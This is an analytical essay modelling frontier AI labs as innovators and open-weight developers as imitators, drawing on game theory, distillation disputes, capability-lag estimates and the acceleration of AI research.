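Cerqueti and colleagues give Mauritius as an example of a market left to imitators. After large Western fashion companies moved their production elsewhere, local firms that had acquired the know-how went on making imitations of their brands. For AI, the question is whether open-weight developers could keep going if frontier developers stopped producing anything new to copy.

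The equations are least reliable in these extreme cases. Cerqueti and colleagues derive them from a model of firms' entry decisions by approximating the entry rates near one particular combination of N and M, and the approximation may be poor when one group has almost vanished. They leave estimating the parameters for real markets to future research.

### Identical firms in different roles

Copying can split even identical firms into an innovator and an imitator. *One-Way Spillovers, Endogenous Innovator/Imitator Roles, and Research Joint Ventures* (Amir and Wooders, 2000) models two identical firms that first choose how much research to do and then compete in the market. Knowledge leaks only from the firm that does more research to the firm that does less. The paper proves that the two firms always end up doing different amounts of research.

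Suppose that both firms do the same amount of research and that half of any lead leaks to the other firm. If one firm does one unit less research, it falls only half a unit behind, because half of its rival's lead leaks back to it. If it instead does one unit more, its own technology advances a full unit and its rival's advances half a unit. If a firm's profit depends more on its own technology than on its rival's, at least one of these moves must be profitable, so equal effort cannot last.

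The firms also end up with different sizes. A companion paper, *Effects of One-Way Spillovers on Market Shares, Industry Price, Welfare* (1999), shows that the differences in market share and profit depend on how much knowledge leaks and how much research costs. Since the firms start out identical, the theory doesn't determine which one will lead, but in a real industry a small head start could decide it.

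### The copying game

The copying game is a simple illustration that combines what imitators gain with what innovators lose. Its numbers are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy, and do not come from data on AI or any other industry. A share x of firms innovate and the rest imitate. Four quantities determine what they earn (b and c have new meanings here):

- b is an innovator's revenue if all its rivals innovate too.
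- c is the cost of innovating.
- θ, the copying fraction, is the share of an innovation's value that an imitator obtains when everyone else innovates.
- e, the erosion, is the fraction of an innovator's revenue that would be lost if all its rivals were imitators.

An innovator then earns b(1 − e(1 − x)) − c, and an imitator earns θbx. The imitator's payoff is proportional to x because imitators can copy only from rivals that innovate.

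Copying appears to be free in these formulas, which is unrealistic for AI. But if it costs every imitator a fixed amount, and c stands for the *extra* cost of innovating, then every firm earns that much less and the comparison between the two strategies stays the same.

The payoff gap between innovating and imitating is

b(1 − e) − c − b(θ − e)x

Setting it to zero gives the share at which both earn the same:

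x* = [b(1 − e) − c] / [b(θ − e)]

The mix at this share is stable if each strategy is worth adopting when it is rare. A lone innovator among imitators keeps revenue of b(1 − e), which covers its cost if b(1 − e) > c. A lone imitator among innovators earns θb while they earn b − c, so it does better than they do if θb > b − c.

Dividing both conditions by b makes them easier to compare. The quantity 1 − c/b is an innovator's profit margin when it has no imitators to contend with. Both kinds of firm persist if the copying fraction is above this margin and erosion is below it. With b = 10 and c = 4, the margin is 0.6, and there are four possible outcomes:

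| | Erosion below 0.6 | Erosion above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Copying fraction above 0.6** | Both persist | Everyone imitates |
| **Copying fraction below 0.6** | Everyone innovates | The starting share decides |

In the base case, θ = 0.8 and there is no erosion. Innovators always earn 6, because imitators sell only to customers whom innovators would not have served. A lone imitator earns 8, so imitation spreads, and imitators earn less as it does. Once the share of innovators has fallen to 75%, imitators also earn 6, and the population stays at that mix.

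Erosion lowers both the share of innovators and what firms earn. At e = 0.3, a lone innovator among imitators still makes 3, but the stable share of innovators is 60% and every firm earns 4.8. At e = 0.5, the share falls to 33% and earnings to 2.67. Imitators earn less too because there is less to copy.

When erosion is above 0.6, innovators disappear. At e = 0.7, for example, a lone innovator would lose 1, and even in a population of innovators a firm would earn more by imitating. With no innovators left, there is nothing to copy and every firm earns zero, although each would earn 6 if all innovated, which makes this a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a real industry the decline would probably be slower, because firms could keep selling the last thing they copied.

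In the remaining case, with θ = 0.5 and e = 0.7, the formula gives x* = 0.5, but this mix is unstable. If slightly more than half of firms innovate, innovating pays better and eventually every firm does it. If slightly fewer than half do, innovators die out. An industry of imitators would stay that way unless more than half of its firms switched to innovating together, because any firm that innovated alone would lose money.

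This case requires imitators to cost innovators more revenue than they gain themselves. A company that gives its product away can do this, because the innovator loses paying customers and the imitator gains few. Most of the benefit goes to customers, whose gains are not counted in the payoffs.

### How much a lag protects innovators

So far θ has been a fixed number, but a copier that arrives late gets less. Suppose that an innovation earns money at a rate that falls by a proportion δ each month, and that an imitator earns at the same rate as an innovator once it has caught up. If it catches up after L months, the fraction of the innovation's total value still to come is

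θ = exp(−δL)

At δ = 5% a month, θ = 0.8 corresponds to a lag of about four and a half months. Using b = 10 and c = 4 again, longer and shorter lags give the following results:

| Lag | Copying fraction | Share of innovators, no erosion | Share of innovators, erosion 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.95 | 63% | 46% |
| 3 months | 0.86 | 70% | 54% |
| 6 months | 0.74 | 81% | 68% |
| 9 months | 0.64 | 94% | 89% |
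| 12 months | 0.55 | 100% | 100% |

Imitators survive only if θ is above 0.6, which means a lag of less than about 10 months. If the lag is longer, a firm earns more by innovating than by waiting to copy. The limit is the same in both columns because a lone imitator is too small to reduce any firm's revenue.

The 10-month limit depends heavily on the assumed δ. If value faded at 10% a month, the limit would be about five months, and at 2.5% it would be about 20. The formula also assumes a late copy sells for the same price as the original. If imitators have to charge less, θ is lower and the limit is shorter.

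The table probably understates what a short lag does to innovators, because it holds erosion constant. Few customers would put off buying for nine months to save money, but many might wait one month. A shrinking lag would therefore raise erosion as well as the copying fraction. If that pushed erosion above the innovators' profit margin, the industry would go from a stable mix to one in which nobody innovates.

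### Rogers' paradox

In the base case, every firm earns 6 at the stable mix, the same as it would if copying were impossible and all firms innovated. Better copying does not raise earnings. If θ rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the share of innovators falls from 75% to 67%, but every firm still earns 6. The first firms to imitate gain, but later imitators compete this gain away.

The anthropologist Alan Rogers found the same pattern in 1988 in a model of how people learn. *Model 18*, an online tutorial, gives the example of wild mushrooms, where eating what a healthy neighbour eats is safer than trying mushrooms at random. Individual learners in Rogers' model put effort into finding out what works, while social learners copy other people with less effort but risk learning something out of date. Social learners do better than individual learners when they are rare. As they spread, fewer people gather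 new information, and their advantage shrinks until both kinds do equally well. Individual learners still do only as well as they did before anyone copied, so the average is the same as in a population without social learning. Rogers' result became known as a paradox because people commonly assume that culture makes humans more successful.

The argument requires only that copying is profitable at first, that it becomes less profitable as it spreads, and that it doesn't affect those being copied. Erosion violates the last condition and makes the outcome worse. At e = 0.3, firms earn 4.8 at the stable mix, compared with 6 if copying were impossible. *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved* similarly reports that when learners are spread out in space, social learning can become more common even while it lowers average success below that of individual learners.

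The main reply to Rogers is that people can both copy and innovate. *Critical Social Learning* adds people who copy first and work things out for themselves only if what they copied is unsatisfactory. This strategy always does better than pure copying and usually better than pure individual learning. It is also evolutionarily stable unless copying is very unreliable.

The same idea applies to the copying game. Suppose a selective firm checks one random rival, copies it if it has an innovation, and innovates otherwise. In the base case, copying successfully earns 8 and innovating earns 6. At the stable mix, where 75% of firms innovate, the first selective firm would average 7.5 while every other firm averages 6. If all firms became selective, the shares would settle at half innovating and half copying, with average earnings of 7. A pure innovator among them would earn 6, and a pure imitator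 would average only 4 because it would find nothing to copy half the time. Even with erosion at 0.3, selective firms would average 6.25, more than the 6 they would earn without any copying.

Selective firms gain because they pay to innovate only when they have nothing to copy. *Resolving Rogers' Paradox with Specialized Hybrid Learners* finds that in a more complex environment where each learner has limited mental resources, learners who both copy and innovate can also specialise, and the whole population does better.

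These replies assume that a firm that usually copies can still innovate when it needs to. An AI developer would have to keep researchers and computing power available even while it follows others. In the base case, selective firms earn an average of 1 more than pure innovators, so copying would leave the industry better off only if this readiness cost less than 1 per firm.

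## How open-weight developers copy, and how far behind they are

Open-weight developers are the obvious candidates for the imitators in the copying game. How well they fit depends on how much of their progress comes from frontier developers and how long frontier advances take to reach them.

The strongest downloadable models in December 2026 are Chinese. They come from Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi; Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), which makes GLM; Alibaba, which makes Qwen; and DeepSeek, MiniMax and Xiaomi. On the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts old and new models on one scale, Raschka gives Kimi K3.1 Pro 337 points and Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model on public sale, 368. The strongest American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, came out on 1 December and scores 323.

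Western open-weight developers were much further behind the frontier than Chinese ones until October, when Meta released Muse Spark Open and the American start-up Reflection announced its first model, Beam. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, counts more than twenty Chinese open-weight models that would have been ahead of the best Western one without these releases. Google, Nvidia, OpenAI, the American start-up Thinking Machines and the French company Mistral also release open-weight models.

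### How advances reach followers

Followers have far less computing power than frontier developers. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A follower on that budget has to get much more out of each chip to stay within months of the frontier, and copying is one way to do that.

The simplest way to copy is to read what others publish. Frontier developers keep many details secret, but outsiders can often work out the rest. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, even though little information was public. Frontier developers can copy followers more easily, because anyone can examine the internals of an open-weight model.

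Staff also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, as some researchers did when they left OpenAI for Mistral. But Epoch AI doubts that this helps followers much overall, because frontier developers hire from everyone else and pay better. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

Developers can sometimes copy an advance just by knowing that it works. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Several other developers had reasoning models within months, and some used several times less computing power for training. OpenAI had taken the risk that the idea would fail. Once it succeeded, the others could commit people and chips to it with much more confidence. A frontier developer can hardly prevent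 this kind of copying, since it has to show customers what its product can do.

Suppliers also spread advances. Leading American labs pay very large sums for new training data and for simulated environments where models practise tasks. Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, reports that followers often buy the same material later at a steep discount.

Even so, copying takes time and computing power. A firm that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Z.AI also use more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which would be unnecessary if they could copy frontier developers' results directly.

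### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger model, the teacher. In the original 2015 version, the student learned to match the probabilities that the teacher assigned to possible answers. As Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains, developers now usually send the teacher questions, save its answers and train the student to produce similar text. This method doesn't require access to the teacher's weights, so anyone with an account can use it.

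Distillation is a standard technique. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls it legitimate and notes that frontier developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that most leading developers have also begun to train separate expert models and distil them into one. Anthropic objects to competitors distilling its models without permission.

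In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is one request and its answer. Just Security attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave larger figures:

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
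|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.AI | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The periods differ, so the totals are hard to compare. Per day, DeepSeek's campaign was more than three times the size of Moonshot's.

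The US government has made similar accusations. In a joint report described in Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026), three security agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (word fragments) from American models since late 2024. According to CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". OpenAI also accused Moonshot on 30 September, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

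One accusation concerns Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. Fable 5 came out five weeks before Kimi K3, by Raschka's dates. Five weeks is probably too short to train a model of Kimi K3's size from scratch, but it could be long enough to improve one in the last stages of training, which is what the agencies allege happened.

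None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. In *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), researchers said there was no good evidence of distillation in Kimi K3's case, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations. In a July letter, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face defended distillation as an essential technique and asked policymakers not to confuse it with unauthorised data collection.

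Anthropic can see the requests sent to its own models, so its figures are good evidence that someone collected answers on a huge scale. Identifying who was behind an account is harder, though Anthropic expresses high confidence in its identifications, and knowing how much the answers improved another company's model is harder still. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how important distillation is to Chinese AI as a whole.

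### How much distillation narrows the gap

Epoch AI examined cases in which developers had described their methods. DeepSeek distilled its R1 reasoning model into several versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. On a test of graduate-level science questions, some of the resulting models matched others that had used several times more computing power in their initial training, and the saving was far greater on a mathematics test. But gains on one test may not carry over to others. Olmo 3, whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training data, though other improvements may explain part of that saving.

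The amount of data needed is not a serious obstacle to copying. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from its exchanges with Claude.

A small model cannot learn everything from a larger one, however. R1 scored 71.5% on the science test, compared with 62.1% for the largest distilled Qwen model (32 billion parameters) and 33.8% for the smallest (1.5 billion). Distilled models can also be worse at other work than at benchmarks, especially if the work requires a lot of factual knowledge. To reason well in many settings, a model usually has to learn from its own trial and error, so a follower still needs the equipment and staff for that training.

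Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap in computing power by a factor of several but does not close it. For example, if distillation made a follower's chips four times as productive, the leader would still have 2.5 times as much effective computing power.

Beren's *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) agrees that distillation helps but argues that Chinese labs would not slow down much without it. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, worst for independent labs such as Moonshot, because large technology companies have plenty of their own data. Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation can greatly improve a model's coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the accused companies collected. These claims are compatible, because a company can gain a lot from distillation and still have an alternative that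 costs only somewhat more.

That second-best method could include distilling from a different teacher model. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, expects developers to distil increasingly from open-weight models, which are easier to work with. Many developers can then distil from one strong open-weight model, even if they have no access to Claude or GPT. In the copying game, the copying fraction therefore depends partly on what other followers have already copied.

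### Measurements of the lag

The capability lag is the time between a frontier model reaching a level and an open-weight model matching it. Published estimates range from two months to ten:

| What was compared | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 months |
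| Eight private benchmarks | 2026 | 8–10 months |
| Furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cyber capability | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
| Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by an average of three months, or about seven points. For the first five months of 2026, it found that they trailed closed models by an average of four months, or eight points, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as a slight widening. The cyber and furniture results, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, each cover a single kind of ability.

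For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high, then counts the days between the closed model's release and the day the open model's weights became public. By this measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Amazon's Ergo was 175.

The figures for public and private benchmarks come from a comparison based on about 110 data points. Each data point is the number of months between the first closed model and the first open model to cross a threshold on a benchmark, with thresholds usually set every five percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7 judged which crossings were reliable enough to include, and people overruled it in several cases. On both kinds of benchmark, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown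 since.

### Why the measurements differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. If a benchmark's questions are public, they can end up in a model's training data, or developers can tune the model to that kind of question. Private benchmarks make both harder, so the longer lag on them suggests that public tests make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. But to keep the questions secret, people who run private tests often access Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. Some private benchmarks are also not fully private. OpenAI has had access to part of one, which could exaggerate the gap.

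Another reason is timing, because an open-weight model's lag grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model replaces it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, went from 64 days behind to 93 in 29 days. If a new open-weight leader arrived every 90 days and was always 64 days behind at release, the average lag over the whole period would be 109 days. One person could then report the lag at release, about two months, while another could report the average, more than three and a half months.

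The estimated lag also depends on the rule for matching models. Epoch AI scores Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, at 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released 153 days earlier, scored 153.5, so Raschka's method would put Kimi K2.6 at least five months behind on that index. Epoch AI also compares the average gap of eight points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The scores are uncertain, since Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, which includes the estimate for GPT-5.5.

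All of these comparisons use models with public scores, but frontier developers also have unreleased models. According to Epoch AI's data, OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. Measuring the lag from the announcement instead of the release would make it almost four months longer, although the two versions may not have been identical. Models that a developer never announces could make the lag longer still.

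Anthropic does not offer Claude Mythos to the general public, but according to Ruberry, the company has warned that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 rivals Mythos at hacking. A follower that is months behind can therefore be the first to give the public a capability that a frontier developer has held back.

The lag behind released models is the better one for estimating how much revenue a follower can take, because customers can buy only released models. The lag behind unreleased models matters more for judging who is ahead in research. Customers also care more about their own tasks than about an average of many benchmarks. For example, a bank that needs help with cybersecurity would have to wait six or seven months for an open-weight model as good as today's closed ones. Most of these estimates are below the ten-month limit for imitators in the copying game, but that limit depends on an assumed rate at which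 innovations lose value.

### Whether "imitator" is the right word

Open-weight developers also invent things. DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of a long text. It also introduced group relative policy optimization, in which a model tries the same problem several times and learns from how each attempt compares with the others. This method makes training cheaper because it doesn't need a second model to estimate how good each answer is. Epoch AI suggests that a shortage of chips pushes followers towards such inventions. A frontier developer may prefer proven methods because a failed experiment in a huge training run costs it much more.

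But most of the largest advances, including reasoning models and the discovery of how performance grows with computing power, came from OpenAI and Google. DeepSeek copied the idea of a reasoning model, but worked out much of the method itself and published it. In this it resembles the selective firms in the replies to Rogers' paradox, which copy what they can and innovate where they have to.

Copying also goes from China to the United States. Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the later training of its model Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. This was legal because Moonshot had released the model, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic do not allow their models to be used this way. If Moonshot learned from Claude, some of Inkling's ability may have come from Anthropic through Moonshot.

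Some companies release both frontier and open-weight models. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, on 5 August 2025 and the much stronger GPT-5 two days later. In Epoch AI's data, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8, slightly less than OpenAI's o3-mini from six months earlier, and GPT-5 scores 150. OpenAI did not have to copy anyone to make gpt-oss and could choose how far behind its open-weight model would be.

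Meta did much the same in October 2026. It first released Muse Wonder, a closed model that Lambert places close behind Anthropic's best model and level with the best from OpenAI and Google on traditional benchmarks. A few days later it released Muse Spark Open, which Lambert thinks is an earlier Meta model, Muse Spark 1.2, with extra safety training.

It helps to keep two questions apart: whether a model is at the frontier, and whether anyone can download it.

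| | Weights private | Weights public |
|---|---|---|
| **At or near the frontier** | Claude Fable 5.2, Muse Wonder | None in December 2026 |
| **Behind the frontier** | Qwen 3.6 Plus | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Muse Spark Open, gpt-oss |

"Open-weight" describes how a company releases a model, while "imitator" describes where the company's advances come from. A developer that relies on others' advances is an imitator in the copying game whether or not it publishes its weights. Qwen 3.6 Plus, for example, comes from a follower, but customers can use it only through Alibaba or another host. Muse Spark Open is downloadable, but its developer also funds frontier research. The two categories overlap a great deal at present because most leading open-weight models come from companies that do not lead in research.

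### A stable lag is not a stable mix

Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind the frontier when it came out in July 2024, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. The gap was nearly the same both times, even though the lead in open-weight models had passed from Meta to Chinese companies in between, as *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) describes.

The lag compares only the best open-weight model with the best closed one, so a single successful follower is enough to keep it short. The lag could stay the same even if nine out of ten followers went bankrupt, or if ten frontier developers merged into two. It could also double while the number of companies of each kind stayed the same. Evolutionary game theory predicts the share of companies of each kind, so a steady lag cannot confirm its predictions.

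The lag has varied somewhat. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agents that carry out long tasks. In each era, a frontier lab jumped ahead with a new approach, then others worked out what it had done and caught up. Epoch AI guesses that the lag has stayed within a narrow range because the gap in computing power has not changed much. American companies are now building far larger data centres, while export controls limit Chinese companies' access to chips, so Epoch AI thinks the gap may widen over the next two or three years.

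### Measuring the mix

In the copying game, x is the share of firms that innovate, so counting firms is the most direct way to measure it. The result depends heavily on which firms count as frontier developers. Lambert puts OpenAI and Anthropic in the top tier, Google and xAI in the second, and asks where Meta belongs. If these five are frontier developers and Moonshot, Z.AI, Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Xiaomi, Amazon, Reflection, Thinking Machines and Mistral are followers, one third of the 15 companies are at the frontier. If only the top tier counts, the share is 13%. Neither figure includes the many smaller developers, and Meta and Google fit in both groups.

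Usage is evidence of which kind of model people prefer. Several of the most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models through one account, are Chinese. Epoch AI warns that this is misleading because most Claude users probably do not go through OpenRouter. Downloads and hosted use also vary among open-weight models. Lambert finds that Western ones get far more use than Chinese ones of the same size and ability, even though the Chinese ones are usually released first.

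Usage figures can also credit the wrong developer. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and returned Claude's answers as Kimi's. A survey would have counted those customers as Kimi users.

Revenue is closest to what the payoffs represent, but there seems to be no public estimate of how it is split between frontier developers and followers. Such an estimate would be hard to make. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, so most people have to use it through a hosting company, and much of what they pay may never reach Moonshot. Companies such as Meta and Google also earn most of their money from other businesses.

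The available figures therefore show that both kinds of developer exist and have many users, but they are not enough to estimate x with any confidence, let alone to tell whether it has settled.

### Entry, exit and switching in 2025 and 2026

Many companies have started releasing open-weight models since DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025. The timeline in Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) includes MiniMax's M1 in June 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Z.AI's GLM-4.5 in July, and OpenAI's gpt-oss in August. Thinking Machines followed in July 2026, Reflection in October, and Amazon, with Ergo, in December.

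Baidu, the Chinese search company, had been committed to closed models but released ERNIE 4.5 openly, citing DeepSeek as a reason. This is a clear case of the switching that the replicator equation describes. Alibaba has moved the other way, keeping the weights of some recent models private.

Meta has changed course on open models more than once. In July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in favour of them. In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model. In August, it released Muse Glimmer, a small open-weight model, followed by Muse Wonder and Muse Spark Open in October.

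Most of these changes concern whether to publish the weights, which a company can decide for each model. Becoming a frontier developer is much harder, and Meta is the best recent example. In Epoch AI's October 2025 data, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, released that April, is seven points behind OpenAI's o1, which came out several months earlier. A year after Maverick, Meta's Muse Spark was less than three points behind GPT-5.4 Pro, one of the best models at the time. Meta could pay for this with the profits of a very large advertising business, which few other followers have.

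Exits are harder to find. The clearest examples are companies that kept developing AI but stopped releasing their best models openly, as Meta did for a time. Two years, with mostly entries, is too short a period to show which strategy works better.

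## Where fixed payoffs fail for AI developers

A population settles into a stable mix only if payoffs stay constant for long enough. Falniowski and Pliś assume the value of the old market is known and constant, and they note that the share of innovators in the Schumpeterian state can change only if the market's parameters do. For AI developers, prices, revenue and the pace of research can change substantially within a year.

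Sandholm's commuter example shows what population games can and cannot describe. They can describe a road that gets slower as more drivers choose it, because a fixed rule links the number of drivers to the travel time. If frost cracks the road a little more every winter, that rule drifts regardless of what the drivers do. If heavy traffic wears the road out, the rule changes with the drivers' choices, so today's choices affect next year's travel times. Drift moves the stable mix, but feedback from the drivers' choices can be more disruptive, because it can keep the population cycling between strategies or push it into a single one.

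### Drifting costs and revenue

When imitators cause no erosion, the stable share of innovators in the copying game is

x* = (1 − c/b) / θ

where c/b is the cost of innovating as a fraction of an innovator's revenue. In the base case, c/b is 0.4, θ is 0.8, and 75% of firms innovate. If c/b rises to 0.7, the share falls to 37.5%. If c/b falls to 0.1, the formula gives more than 100%, which means that innovating earns more than imitating at every mix and imitators disappear. The changeover is at c/b = 0.2.

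AI revenue is growing fast enough to cause changes of this size. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold so far in 2026. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August. If the cost of innovating had stayed the same, eightfold growth would have cut c/b from 0.4 to 0.05 in one year, and imitators would be disappearing.

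But revenue also pays for more computing power, as Todd points out, so c grows too. The stable mix depends on whether revenue or c grows faster, and outsiders can't tell, partly because the same chips can train new models and serve customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how they divide their computing power, which would help outsiders judge.

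Prices are a better guide to δ, the rate at which an innovation loses value in the copying game. According to Mozilla, the price of the cheapest model in GPT-4's class fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly 9% a month. Carey, in *Mozilla Report*, gives figures from an earlier edition, a fall from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years, or about 11% a month. The copying game assumed 5%. At 10%, imitators can survive a lag of at most about five months instead of ten. Some measured lags are below five months and others well above it, so whether imitators can survive would depend on which benchmarks best match what customers want.

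The fall in an old capability's price overstates how fast its value fades, because people buy more as the price falls, and cheaper chips lower the price without anyone losing money. Prices can also rise. On 16 August, DeepSeek raised its charge for output by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla records as the first list-price rise for an open model.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI now does part of the work of building AI. Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026).

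METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining how much AI assistance speeds up Anthropic's work. It reviewed internal performance data, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025.

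The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. For the copying game, 1.4 is probably the better number, because an innovation loses value as the whole industry advances. Using it would raise δ from 5% to 7% a month and shorten the survivable lag from about ten months to about seven.

Most of this evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also tested tasks that need judgement, including one where models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing what to research may therefore stay slow and expensive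 even as doing the research gets cheaper.

Faster research could push the mix either way. Suppose that value fades twice as fast. An imitator with the same lag then gets less, which favours innovators. But an innovation that starts out earning at the same rate and fades twice as fast earns only half as much in total, so b halves unless something else makes up for it. Followers can also use AI to catch up sooner. In the base case, with a lag of about four and a half months, the combinations give very different results:

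| What changes | θ | c/b | Share of innovators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | 0.4 | 75% |
| Value fades twice as fast, total revenue unchanged | 0.64 | 0.4 | 94% |
| The same, and followers catch up twice as fast | 0.80 | 0.4 | 75% |
| Value fades twice as fast, total revenue halves | 0.64 | 0.8 | 31% |
| The same, and followers catch up twice as fast | 0.80 | 0.8 | 25% |

If AI also halved the cost of each innovation, c/b would go back to 0.4 in the last two rows, and the shares would return to 94% and 75%.

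The release history most closely matches the rows in which followers also speed up. Cloutier and colleagues find that OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 213 days on average in the early era, every 120 days in the reasoning era, and every 51 days in the current era of AI agents. Over the same period, the time open models needed to catch up with the first closed model halved twice. Both the pace of releases and the speed of catching up therefore increased about fourfold, so if models lose value at a rate proportional to the pace of releases, the copying fraction hardly changed. Raschka, however, measured nearly the same lag in 2024 and 2026, and a constant lag with faster releases means a lower copying fraction.

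Mozilla has fitted trends to METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. This length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed models, which are about 4.4 months ahead. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. It seems unlikely that both trends will continue, because a developer that relies on copying the leader cannot overtake it that way.

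Frontier developers could also gain more than followers from automated research, since they have stronger unreleased models and far more chips. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that Anthropic's doubled pace rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would already have stopped the acceleration, but still thinks a shortage could matter later. If it does, the companies with the most chips will pull ahead.

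### When followers' prices cut frontier revenue

Joshua Weitz and colleagues extended the replicator equation to payoffs that respond to the mix in *An Oscillating Tragedy of the Commons in Replicator Dynamics with Game-Environment Feedback* (2016). Players share a resource, such as a pasture. Cooperators let it recover and defectors run it down. Its condition, n, goes from 0 (exhausted) to 1 (full). In their main example, defecting pays better when the resource is full and cooperating pays better when it is exhausted. With simple numbers, the model is

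x′ = x(1 − x)(1 − 2n)

n′ = n(1 − n)(3x − 1)

where x is the share of cooperators. If fewer than a third of players cooperate, the pasture deteriorates. Once it is less than half full, cooperating pays better and cooperators spread. The pasture then recovers until defecting pays better again, and the cycle repeats. Both x and n would stay constant at x = 1/3 and n = 1/2, but a population that starts anywhere else with both strategies present circles this point forever. With other payoffs, the swings can grow or die out. Weitz and colleagues find that avoiding collapse requires cooperating to pay when everyone else defects and the resource is exhausted.

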